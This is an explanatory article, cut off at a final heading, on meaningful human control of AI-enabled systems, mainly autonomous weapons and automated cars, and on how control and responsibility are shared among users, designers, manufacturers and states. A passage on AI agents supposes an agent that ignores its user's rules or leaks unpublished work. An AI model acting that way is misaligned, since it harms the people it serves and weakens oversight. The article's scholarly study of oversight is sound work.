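# Human control of AI-enabled systems shared among users, designers, manufacturers and states

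## What human control means and who is involved

Human control of an AI-enabled system means that people can determine what the system does and can be held responsible for the results. These systems use software, often trained on large amounts of data, to do some of the perceiving, choosing or acting that people used to do. Examples are a weapon that selects its own targets, a car that steers and brakes by itself, a program that suggests a diagnosis and an AI agent that answers someone's mail.

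Governments, campaigners and engineers broadly agree that people should stay in control of AI-enabled systems, but they disagree about which people. The usual candidate is the *end user*, the person who works with the system when it acts, such as a driver, a clinician or a weapon operator. Before then, designers have chosen how the system works, a manufacturer has built and tested it, a *deployer* such as a hospital or a military commander has decided to use it in a particular setting, and a state has written rules for all of them. Together these people and bodies make up the *design-use network*. Several of them know more about the system than the end user does, and writers dispute whether they too can hold control, or a share of it.

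### Steering a thing and answering for it

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition, A controls B if A can bring B into any state A likes within B's normal range. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, quotes this definition and splits it into two requirements. A must have an intention about what B does, and A must be able to carry it out.

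Even in this modest sense, control requires more than causing something to happen. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, used remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot redirect it in flight, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft can redirect the aircraft. Control also requires knowledge. The training card, drawing on Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), gives the example of a device with an unlabelled on/off switch. A user who does not know about the switch has no control over the device, while someone who knows about it does. Control is therefore a relation between a particular person and a thing.

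The controller does not have to be close to the machine or be a single person. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of control from several professions. Military writers mean a commander's authority over subordinate organisations, and management writers mean how managers get their staff to carry out a strategy. Only the engineers' definition, manipulating an input so that an output behaves as desired, suggests someone directly operating a machine. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a company can be in control, and any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level.

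Moral philosophers have a more demanding idea of control, which starts from the question of when blame is fair. People can act from their own minds and still lack the control that would make them responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of an agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help someone in the street but cannot do it. This person lacks what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call *guidance control*, which means acting through a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to machines by counting the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They point out a similar distinction in law, where some forms of civil liability require only simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge,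 intention, capacity and opportunity.

Having control of a machine may not make someone responsible for what it does. An operator who can halt a machine at any moment controls it in Dennett's sense, but blaming the operator for the wrong choice seems unfair if nothing on the screen distinguishes a good moment to halt from a bad one.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control", which now dominates the subject, came out of a dispute with the British government. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013. Article 36, the British organisation that hosted the launch and works on legal limits to weapons, published a paper the same day on contradictions in British policy. A minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called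 it "only a small technical step" from a human-authorised strike to an unmanned aircraft firing on its own sensors, and had judged that such a strike could be entirely legal. If the two statements were compatible, "human control" ruled out very little.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore demanded *meaningful* human control, and specified that it meant control over individual attacks. Setting the parameters of a mission beforehand would not be enough. Article 36 listed three requirements:

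- **Information:** the operator, and others responsible for planning the attack, need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action:** a human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

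The first requirement includes planners, who are easy to overlook. Even in the original version, the end user was not the only person who needed information, although the operator took the decisive action.

Human control over weapons was discussed before the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, traces the idea to a 2010 expert statement and a 2012 US directive, but credits Article 36 with the full phrase. Later writers sometimes credit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who supplied a philosophical theory for a term already in use.

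The phrase "meaningful human control" also improved on an older formula. Engineers describe a human as "in the loop" when a system waits for that person's approval, and "on the loop" when the system acts while the person watches and can step in. Neither role guarantees much control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) argued that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015) had made the same point to British members of parliament.

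Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven break the complaint down further. A person in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the more morally important parts, or may have too little information or too few options. Even someone whose deliberate act affects the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances or to judge what the system can actually do. These problems need different remedies. Better displays might help an operator who lacks information, but they would not let the operator undo a choice that designers fixed years earlier.

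The phrase "meaningful human control" quickly became popular with diplomats. At a UN meeting of experts in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, though others wanted more work on it. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for its appeal: it allowed some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and states could use it without attempting the hopeless task of defining "autonomy". The United States kept its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

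The loose wording caused confusion. UNIDIR noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could no longer tell what humans were supposed to control. It also found two interpretations of control. Some took it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that sound design and predictable functioning could be enough, without a person in the loop for each attack. Much of the later dispute over end users and everyone else involved repeats this disagreement.

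The term spread from weapons to other fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied it to automated driving in 2018, and the handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce adds decision-support software and robots in medicine and care. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) treat it as a principle for AI in general, including AI in the courts, though they acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) applies it to authorship and examines what sort of involvement makes a person the author of something produced with generative AI.

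The term "human control" is hardest to apply to AI agents, which carry out long series of small actions on someone's behalf. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so they place much of the control in rules that a person sets beforehand and revises afterwards. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) reports that online communities concerned with agents all speak of human control but mean sharply different things by it, depending on their role.

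### Who knows what, and when they can act

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle. The drone's software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and sends the operators a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco expects the public to argue about whether the operator had meaningful control, but thinks this is the wrong question because developers had set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour long before and a campaign planner had authorised its use in that area.

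The people in such a network differ in what they typically know, what they can change and when they can change it.

| Role | Typically knows | Can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the system senses and decides; weaknesses found in testing | Software, operating limits, the display the end user sees | Before release, and later through updates |
| Manufacturer | Production quality, maintenance needs, faults reported by customers | Build, manuals, warnings, recalls | From production to withdrawal |
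| Deployer | The purpose, the setting, the staff and their training | Whether, where and for how long to use the system | Before each period of use |
| End user | The scene as it unfolds | Starting, stopping or overriding, if the system allows it | Seconds or minutes around the action |
| State | The law, results of official reviews, accident records | Approval, licensing, purchasing, roads and other infrastructure | Mostly years ahead, and again after a harm |

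One actor can fill several roles. A private motorist is usually both deployer and end user, and a state that buys weapons for its own army is both regulator and deployer.

Roles far from the action can still matter. The Hague Convention of 1907 limited how long an unanchored sea mine could stay active, which UNIDIR cites as an example of control through time limits. A drifting mine has no operator, so any human control over it comes from the people who wrote the limit, built it into the mine or obeyed it. Designers also shape what the end user knows. Trabucco notes that an operator may respond differently to a display showing a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to one emphasizing the 5 percent chance that it is not.

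Makers generally know more about the machine, while users know more about the situation in which it is used. UNIDIR warned that a weapon whose behaviour is predictable to its designer may still produce results in the field that a commander could not foresee. The burden on the commander can be heavy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before releasing an autonomous weapon. It includes the likely presence of civilians, which the general's staff may be able to judge, and the software's resistance to enemy tampering, which they probably cannot judge without help from the people who wrote the software. End users also cannot check everything themselves. A pilot inspects the aircraft before take-off but relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors for most of what makes it safe.

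In a simple invented example of this pattern, a partly automated car keeps its lane and brakes by itself while the driver supervises. Its camera can miss a trailer crossing the road when the sun is low. The designer knows about this weakness but not who is driving where this evening. The driver can see that the sun is low but doesn't know that this affects the camera. A trailer pulls across the road and the car does not brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a similar real crash in 2016, in which a driver died after the car's system classified a large white truck as part of the sky.

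*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that if safety depends on people intervening, they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. In the low-sun case, these are split between the designer and the driver. The designer has the information and months to act on it, and could program the car to hand back the driving whenever the sun is low, but cannot brake for this trailer. The driver can brake, but has perhaps two seconds to do so. An alert driver may still see the trailer and stop in time, so the driver's role matters, but a warning would make stopping much easier.

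The manufacturer could also issue that warning, and a company running a fleet of these cars could forbid the automatic mode on evening routes. The state could withhold approval, or keep crossing traffic off the roads where the mode operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest building roads so that cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians never meet them.

### Responsibility before and after a harm

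The duty to prevent a crash is different from accountability for it afterwards. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, following the legal theorists Hart and Cane, illustrates the difference with a police siege that ended in the death of a barrister. Before the shooting, the police had *forward-looking* (prospective) responsibilities, such as protecting bystanders. *Backward-looking* (retrospective) responsibility concerned how far the marksmen and their commanders were accountable for the death. In the car example, the designer, the manufacturer and the driver can all have forward-looking responsibility for the same danger, but backward-looking responsibility is harder to assign.

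Knowledge is again part of the difficulty. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination by genetically modified crops, gives five usual conditions for holding someone responsible after the fact: freedom of action, capacity, foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality. It ties the last three to knowledge. A driver who has never heard of the camera's weakness could hardly foresee this failure. The designer could foresee failures of this kind, but not this particular one on this road.

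The two sorts of responsibility are connected because failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility can itself be the wrongdoing that justifies blame, a point *The Food Warden* takes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Researchers disagree about how tight the connection is. Baum and colleagues, for instance, hold that people who send out an AI agent must answer for what it does even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier.

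A *responsibility gap* is a harm, caused through a system, for which no human can fairly be held responsible. The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a little. Trabucco draws an unusual conclusion from this second idea, that when many people help make a weapon, human judgment can also enter it at many points. But Trabucco does not claim that all these contributions together amount to meaningful human control.

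## The view that the person using the system must control it

Many lawyers, campaigners and philosophers hold that the person using a weapon must consider each particular attack and decide on it. They accept that designers and planners shape what the weapon does, but deny that this work can replace the user's decision. In this debate, "user" covers both the operator at the controls and the commander who orders a particular attack, although that commander is strictly a deployer. It does not cover a general who approves a weapon for a whole campaign.

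### Why it should be the user

The most practical argument for this view is that situations often arise in war that nobody planned for. The Harpy NG, an Israeli munition, can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to strike, with no human input after launch. In that time, the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school. The programmer could not have foreseen this move, and the facts that justified the launch no longer hold. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, use the Harpy to argue for keeping people involved after a weapon's release.

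They also point out that machines and people make different mistakes. In adversarial tests, where researchers look for inputs that fool a system, image classifiers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but the argument holds even if machines are no worse than soldiers on average, as long as there are some cases in which the machine goes badly wrong and a person watching would have noticed.

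The legal argument starts from two principles in the laws of war. Under distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians. Under proportionality, they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Both judgements depend on who is present during the attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that its drafters expected people to judge each attack at the tactical level. Orders from the operational or strategic level would not be enough, and a weapon could not go from one attack to the next without a new human order.

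This inference is reasonable, but the text does not require it. Article 57 also mentions planners, and Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled where one attack ends and another begins in practice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports a similar dispute over whether a "specific military objective" must be a single target or can be a class of targets. Roff and Moyes see the vagueness of "attack" as a reason to insist on human control. If the term could cover a whole campaign, a commander could release a weapon with one order and know almost nothing about the situations in which it later fired.

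Applying these rules also takes a lot of interpretation. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) shows this with the case of civilians who join the fighting and so become lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has published three tests for this: the act must be likely to do enough harm, do it directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers in self-defence may meet the first two tests but not the last. Software might recognise the rifle, but the person's reasons for using it depend on the social setting. Human Rights Watch (2016) similarly describes proportionality as a case-by-case judgement, which lawyers traditionally measure against what a reasonable commander would do.

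Asaro would object even if a machine did all this better than any soldier. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine *can* make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it *ought* to, which no measure of performance can settle. He compares killing with a trial. Due process includes the right to question whether a rule suits the case and to appeal to human understanding, and a machine would take that right away even if its verdicts were accurate. Similarly, Asaro thinks a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the life at stake. Human Rights Watch bases the same conclusion on dignity, arguing that machines reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a life.

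The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that an armed robot is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. But the charge of disrespect applies better to the people who sent the robot, since they arranged for someone to die without anyone deciding to kill that particular person.

Heller (2023) makes a harder objection. These arguments assume a person who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger, and decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law better than soldiers do. Asaro had already answered earlier claims of this kind by arguing that a machine that is good at telling civilians from combatants should advise the soldier, who still decides. This keeps a human in charge, but if the machine is right more often than the soldier, some soldiers will overrule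 it and kill people they would have spared by following its advice. Anyone who relies on the dignity argument has to accept those deaths or show that they would be rare.

The last argument is about responsibility. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. A conviction normally requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the commander to blame a bizarre perceptual error, the programmers to point to their limited role, and the weapon's reviewers to say that nobody can test for every battlefield, and all of them may be right. If one informed person had to approve the strike, a court could ask what that person knew. Roff and Moyes add that existing law makes a commander's liability for subordinates depend on "effective control" over them. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject making the state pay for all damage instead, because compensating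 victims does not condemn the crime.

### A decision close to each attack

Asaro proposes a treaty under which nobody may take human lives without "an informed and considered human decision" about those lives in each use of force. Unlike earlier arms treaties, which dealt with particular weapons or their effects, it would regulate how people decide. It would still allow a lot of automation. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro considers a weapon autonomous when it performs the targeting or engaging step without direct human control.

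The usual name for this demand, a "near-time" decision, comes from the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute the position to both writers. According to SIPRI (2020), the worry behind it is that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences.

"Near" does not specify a number of minutes. The decision has to come late enough for the facts to be current but early enough for the person to think, and in a fast fight there may be no such moment. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) suggests deliberating beforehand and recording the result in an "advance control directive", modelled on the directives patients write for their future medical care. This would help with time pressure but would not satisfy Asaro, because a person writing a directive in advance cannot consider the particular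 people who later come into view.

Roff and Moyes list four elements that make human control over a technology stronger:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** It should fail without causing a catastrophe, and users should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing and why it acted.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use.
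- **Timely action and a capacity for timely intervention.** A person must start the process while the information is still relevant. Another person or another system may do the intervening, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** It falls mainly on the person whose action ties the other parts together, but also on the organisations behind the system.

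Only the decision to start is clearly the user's own. Designers have to make the system predictable, and trainers and intelligence staff provide much of the information. Roff and Moyes accept this, and want people to build human control into development and training before a war and into accountability afterwards. They still think someone at the tactical level has to control an attack.

### How the required control can vary

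Amoroso and Tamburrini developed a version of the view that doesn't demand the same human involvement for every weapon. They begin with three jobs for the human, derived from the arguments about law, responsibility and dignity. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive damage. As an *accountability attractor*, the human meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the attack breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human makes sure that a moral agent, not an artefact, decides about people's lives.

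How much human involvement these jobs need depends on the mission, the place and the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "bridge rules" of the form "if the weapon does this, in this setting, then a human must have this much control". The *if* part covers what the weapon is for, what it attacks, where it operates, and how it senses and moves. The *then* part specifies one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

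| Level | What the program does | What the human does | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere (default) |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses among them | Everywhere (default) |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve each one before the attack | Targets that planners picked earlier; human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
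| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | Purely defensive systems aimed at objects |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission's goals beforehand | Nowhere, unless the limits on time and area are extremely tight |

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, would qualify for level 4 because it works too fast for a person to approve each shot and does not target people. A system that attacks people in an empty desert would need level 3, because someone has to check before each attack whether the people in view are wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini would move weapons that loiter, learn or operate in a swarm towards levels 1 and 2, because such weapons are harder to predict. A working paper submitted to the UN's expert group, CCW GGE (2019), similarly states that the need for direct human control increases with the complexity of the task and environment.

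By default, Levels 1 and 2 apply to every weapon until states agree on an exception. This puts the burden of justification on whoever wants a weapon to have more autonomy, but states could take years to agree on a treaty that allows useful exceptions.

The British Brimstone missile shows why this is more flexible than requiring a person to press the button. A crew can fire a salvo at a particular line of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1 because a person chose those tanks, even if no one assigned a tank to each missile. In another mode, the missile searches a "kill box", an area marked out by the operator, for anything that fits its target description. The crew still presses the button, but the missile in effect picks the target, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it. An earlier Brimstone had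 only this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let crews choose targets by laser.

At levels 3 and 4, an approval or veto is meaningful only if the person giving it understands the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want designers to build weapons that give operators comprehensible information and reasons for each suggested target. They also want armed forces to train operators in the weapon's known and likely limits.

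### What the Red Cross asked for in August 2026

The ICRC favours banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. A position paper from the ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, strikes when signals from the surroundings match a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what it will hit.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commented on draft rules for lethal autonomous weapons shortly before the UN group adopted its report on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The ICRC wanted states to keep a ban on using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. SIPRI assigns this duty of foresight to the humans legally responsible for using the weapon,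 which makes sense because the effects depend on where and when someone uses it. Users must be able to foresee what the weapon may do in the particular attack and keep its effects within lawful bounds, though they don't have to name every target in advance.

The ICRC also wanted to keep a requirement of human judgement and control, along with the practical measures for carrying it out. Other demands concern things that a user in the field cannot do:

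- **Developers and the states that commission or buy weapons** would have to test them in realistic and varied environments and make sure that they identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably. The ICRC calls these steps essential to making human control meaningful.
- **States** would have to ban the development and use of weapons that the presence or approach of a person triggers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them.
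- **States** would also have to restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The last restriction would make the user's job easier. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers. A user who attacks the bus has to know whether it will still be a military target when the weapon strikes, which is much less of a problem with a tank. The ban on anti-personnel weapons, which was missing from the draft, would take the decision away from users altogether. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, renewed the call for this ban in December.

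### What the user has to know

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives an exact definition of the control a commander needs, which he calls *robust tracking control*. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the commander can give such that:

1. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

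A commander does not control the outcome "the weapon destroys the radar on the hill and harms nobody" if the launch would produce it only when no truck drives past, and trucks often do. The outcome can also be probabilistic, so control does not require certainty.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also require commanders to have good grounds for thinking that the battlefield matches their picture of it in the relevant respects. Those grounds are weaker in cluttered places, and weaker still where several autonomous systems react to one another.

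Together with Roff and Moyes's list, this gives a fairly exact account of what the user has to know about a particular attack:

- what the attack should achieve and what it must avoid;
- what the weapon will treat as a target, and under what conditions it is likely to get this wrong;
- who and what else may be in the area for as long as the weapon is active;
- whether anyone can still stop the weapon, how, and until when.

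Roff and Moyes accept that users will depend on information from other people, and that other systems may be needed to establish how far to trust it. Users must be able to make a prediction about the particular attack from that information, but they don't need to understand the code. The driver in the low-sun example could not make that kind of prediction about the car.

### Control in name only

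A user who lacks this knowledge seems to have only nominal control. Asaro describes a poorly trained person who sits at a screen, checks a stream of targets and presses a button to authorise each strike. With too little time or information, Asaro says, such a person may be no better than an automaton. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which considers certification of weapons as an alternative to human control, adds that people under time pressure decide badly. It cites the American F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Experiments can show how common such failures are, but the objection has force even if they are rare, because a rule that puts the user in charge would blame a user like Asaro's for mistakes they lacked the means to avoid.

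Defenders of the view reply that the user's ignorance is a reason to restrict or ban the system. Asaro calls it irresponsible to design systems that are likely to make people decide without adequate time or information. Engineers may be able to reduce a human to the level of a machine, but this doesn't justify lowering the standard for lethal decisions. The ICRC (2022) has likewise recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. On this reply, the view implies that if no user of a weapon can know enough, nobody may use it.

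The reply is consistent, and it is strongest for weapons that attack people, where a mistaken strike is irreversible and commanders can often choose another weapon. It is less convincing for civilian technology. Few drivers can predict when their car's automatic braking will fail, yet banning it would probably cause more deaths. Even for weapons, the people who build, test and review a system have to find out whether it is too unpredictable to use, because an uninformed user cannot. Opponents of the user-centred view consider this work a form of control rather than, as its defenders hold, a precondition for it.

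## The view that any informed person in the chain can supply control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a designer, inspector or programmer can supply the understanding needed for meaningful human control, even if the user lacks it. Nobody has to decide on each attack or watch each drive, but the system must meet two conditions. *Tracking* requires its behaviour to change with the relevant facts and human reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one human to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

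### Guidance control

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human action. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes beyond their control, such as genes and upbringing. *Compatibilists* think they can, as long as they have the right sort of control over what they do. This view suits a theory about machines because it bases responsibility on how the people and the machine are connected, not on a special power that only humans have. If responsibility depended on such a power, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to end it.

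Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, and by control they mean guidance control. The "mechanism" in their definition is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation, habit or a craving. It responds to reasons if it enables the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Suppose a shopper steals a coat but would have left it alone if a guard had been watching. That shopper's mechanism responds to reasons, but a compulsive thief's may not if he would have taken the coat even in front of the guard. The guard is imagined only to test the mechanism, so it doesn't matter whether the shopper could have arranged for one to be there.

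The mechanism must also be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means they believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and cannot blame the coin afterwards. Brainwashed people do not own their mechanism because, although their behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons are someone else's.

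Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon or a car as part of this mechanism. The whole arrangement of people, software and displays therefore has to respond to reasons, though the machine itself doesn't need moral understanding. Someone also has to take responsibility for the arrangement.

### Tracking the facts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to define "responding". Nozick wanted to explain why a justified true belief may not be knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. The viewer comes back from making coffee, sees Federer serving a match point and switches off the television, sure that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play later resumes and Federer does win.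 The viewer's belief that Federer is the champion is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

For a person S to know a proposition P, Nozick requires that:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were not true, S would not believe it;
4. if P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition, because if Nadal had won, the viewer would still believe that Federer had. The third and fourth conditions are *subjunctive conditionals*, which concern what would happen if things were different. The fourth adds a requirement even when P is already true, because it also covers slightly different situations in which P is still true. A belief that meets both conditions follows the facts as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature.

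The same test works for a machine. Suppose a commander uses a sensor system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks this fact if:

- were there no children, it would not report any; and
- were there children, it would report them.

A system that always reports "no children" will often be right, but it fails the second condition. The system doesn't have to be infallible. Machine-learning software works with probabilities, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose, and the account doesn't specify a threshold.

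Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a program that sorts photos of wolves and huskies to show that good results are not the same as tracking. As they tell it, the program sorted new photos without fail, but it turned out to be looking at the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. To track wolves, it would have to meet three conditions:

1. shown a wolf, it answers "wolf";
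2. if it were shown a husky, against any of a great variety of backgrounds, it would not answer "wolf";
3. if it were shown a wolf, against any of those backgrounds, it would answer "wolf".

The snow detector meets the first condition in a typical photo. It fails the second when the photo shows a husky in snow, and the third when the photo shows a wolf on grass.

In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used 20 training photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Two predictions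 were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photos with explanations showing which parts of the image led to each prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

The sample was small, and the students answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The explanations come from covering parts of a photo and checking how the classifier's answer changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined the husky photo and found that the explanation depended on the colour of the cover. Covering snow with its own average colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, and black covers led to a different explanation. This casts doubt on the explanation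 of that photo, but not on the test with 60 photos, where the classifier's answers followed the background.

The students' first answers matter most for human control. More than a third of the students trusted a system that tracked the wrong thing, even though they had relevant training and had been shown two of its mistakes. Watching a system do fairly well is therefore a poor way to find out what it tracks.

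### Tracking human reasons

A system also has to track the reasons of the people behind it. If there are children at the target, the commander has a reason not to attack. If the supposed children turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change too. A weapon can fail to track these reasons by mistaking children for fighters, or by recognising them as children and firing anyway.

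Whether a device tracks something can also depend on what its users know. Suppose a fuel gauge always shows ten percent more fuel than there is. It works for a crew that knows about the error and allows for it, but not for a crew that doesn't know.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate people from the effects. A system that happens to respond well doesn't meet this standard unless someone can show that it would also do so in other situations.

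The definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control without always following the reasons of its operator or deployer, if it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers. They would require an automated car to obey all the traffic rules set by the public authorities and some of the unwritten conventions among road users, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. If the car won't break the speed limit for a driver who is late for a meeting, it is still under control on this account because it is following the legislators' reasons, though the driver may feel that it is out of control.

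The relevant reasons depend on the setting. A car doesn't have to respond to the laws of war, and a care robot should respond more to a person's distress than a shop robot should. Choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision, so people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

Baum and colleagues argue that AI agents make both conditions harder to meet than the original account anticipated. New employees learn an employer's priorities from colleagues, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. An AI agent hasn't been socialised like this, and talking to it may not reliably correct its dispositions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It might write each reply competently and still damage relations with collaborators or reveal unpublished work.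 The rules its user sets beforehand therefore have to spell out the user's values and when the agent must stop and ask. This can fail if the instructions are poor, the system translates them badly, the agent doesn't comply, or the user misses the problem when inspecting the logs afterwards. Different people may be responsible in each case.

### Tracing and the duty to check beforehand

Tracing is familiar from drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but we still blame the driver because the responsibility *traces* back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Philosophers mostly apply this idea to one person's earlier and later actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to groups of people who work with intelligent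 machines.

Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which can swerve away from other planes. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally leave the manoeuvre to the system, but they may override it in some cases, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. If a pilot needs to override the system and the cockpit does not allow it, the pilot can no longer prevent the collision but may still be responsible for it. Van den Hoven had argued in 1998 that pilots have to find out before they start whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else inspect it. A pilot who could have checked and didn't is responsible because of that earlier failure.

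This duty applies to users in general. Designers and producers have a matching duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult, and they are partly responsible for the user's ability to act responsibly. If a careful pilot relied on an inspector who did a bad job, responsibility may lie with the inspector. The driver of the low-sun car ought to read the manual, but if the manual doesn't mention the camera's weakness, responsibility moves up the chain to the people who left the warning out.

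Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that some people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame afterwards.

### One person with both kinds of understanding

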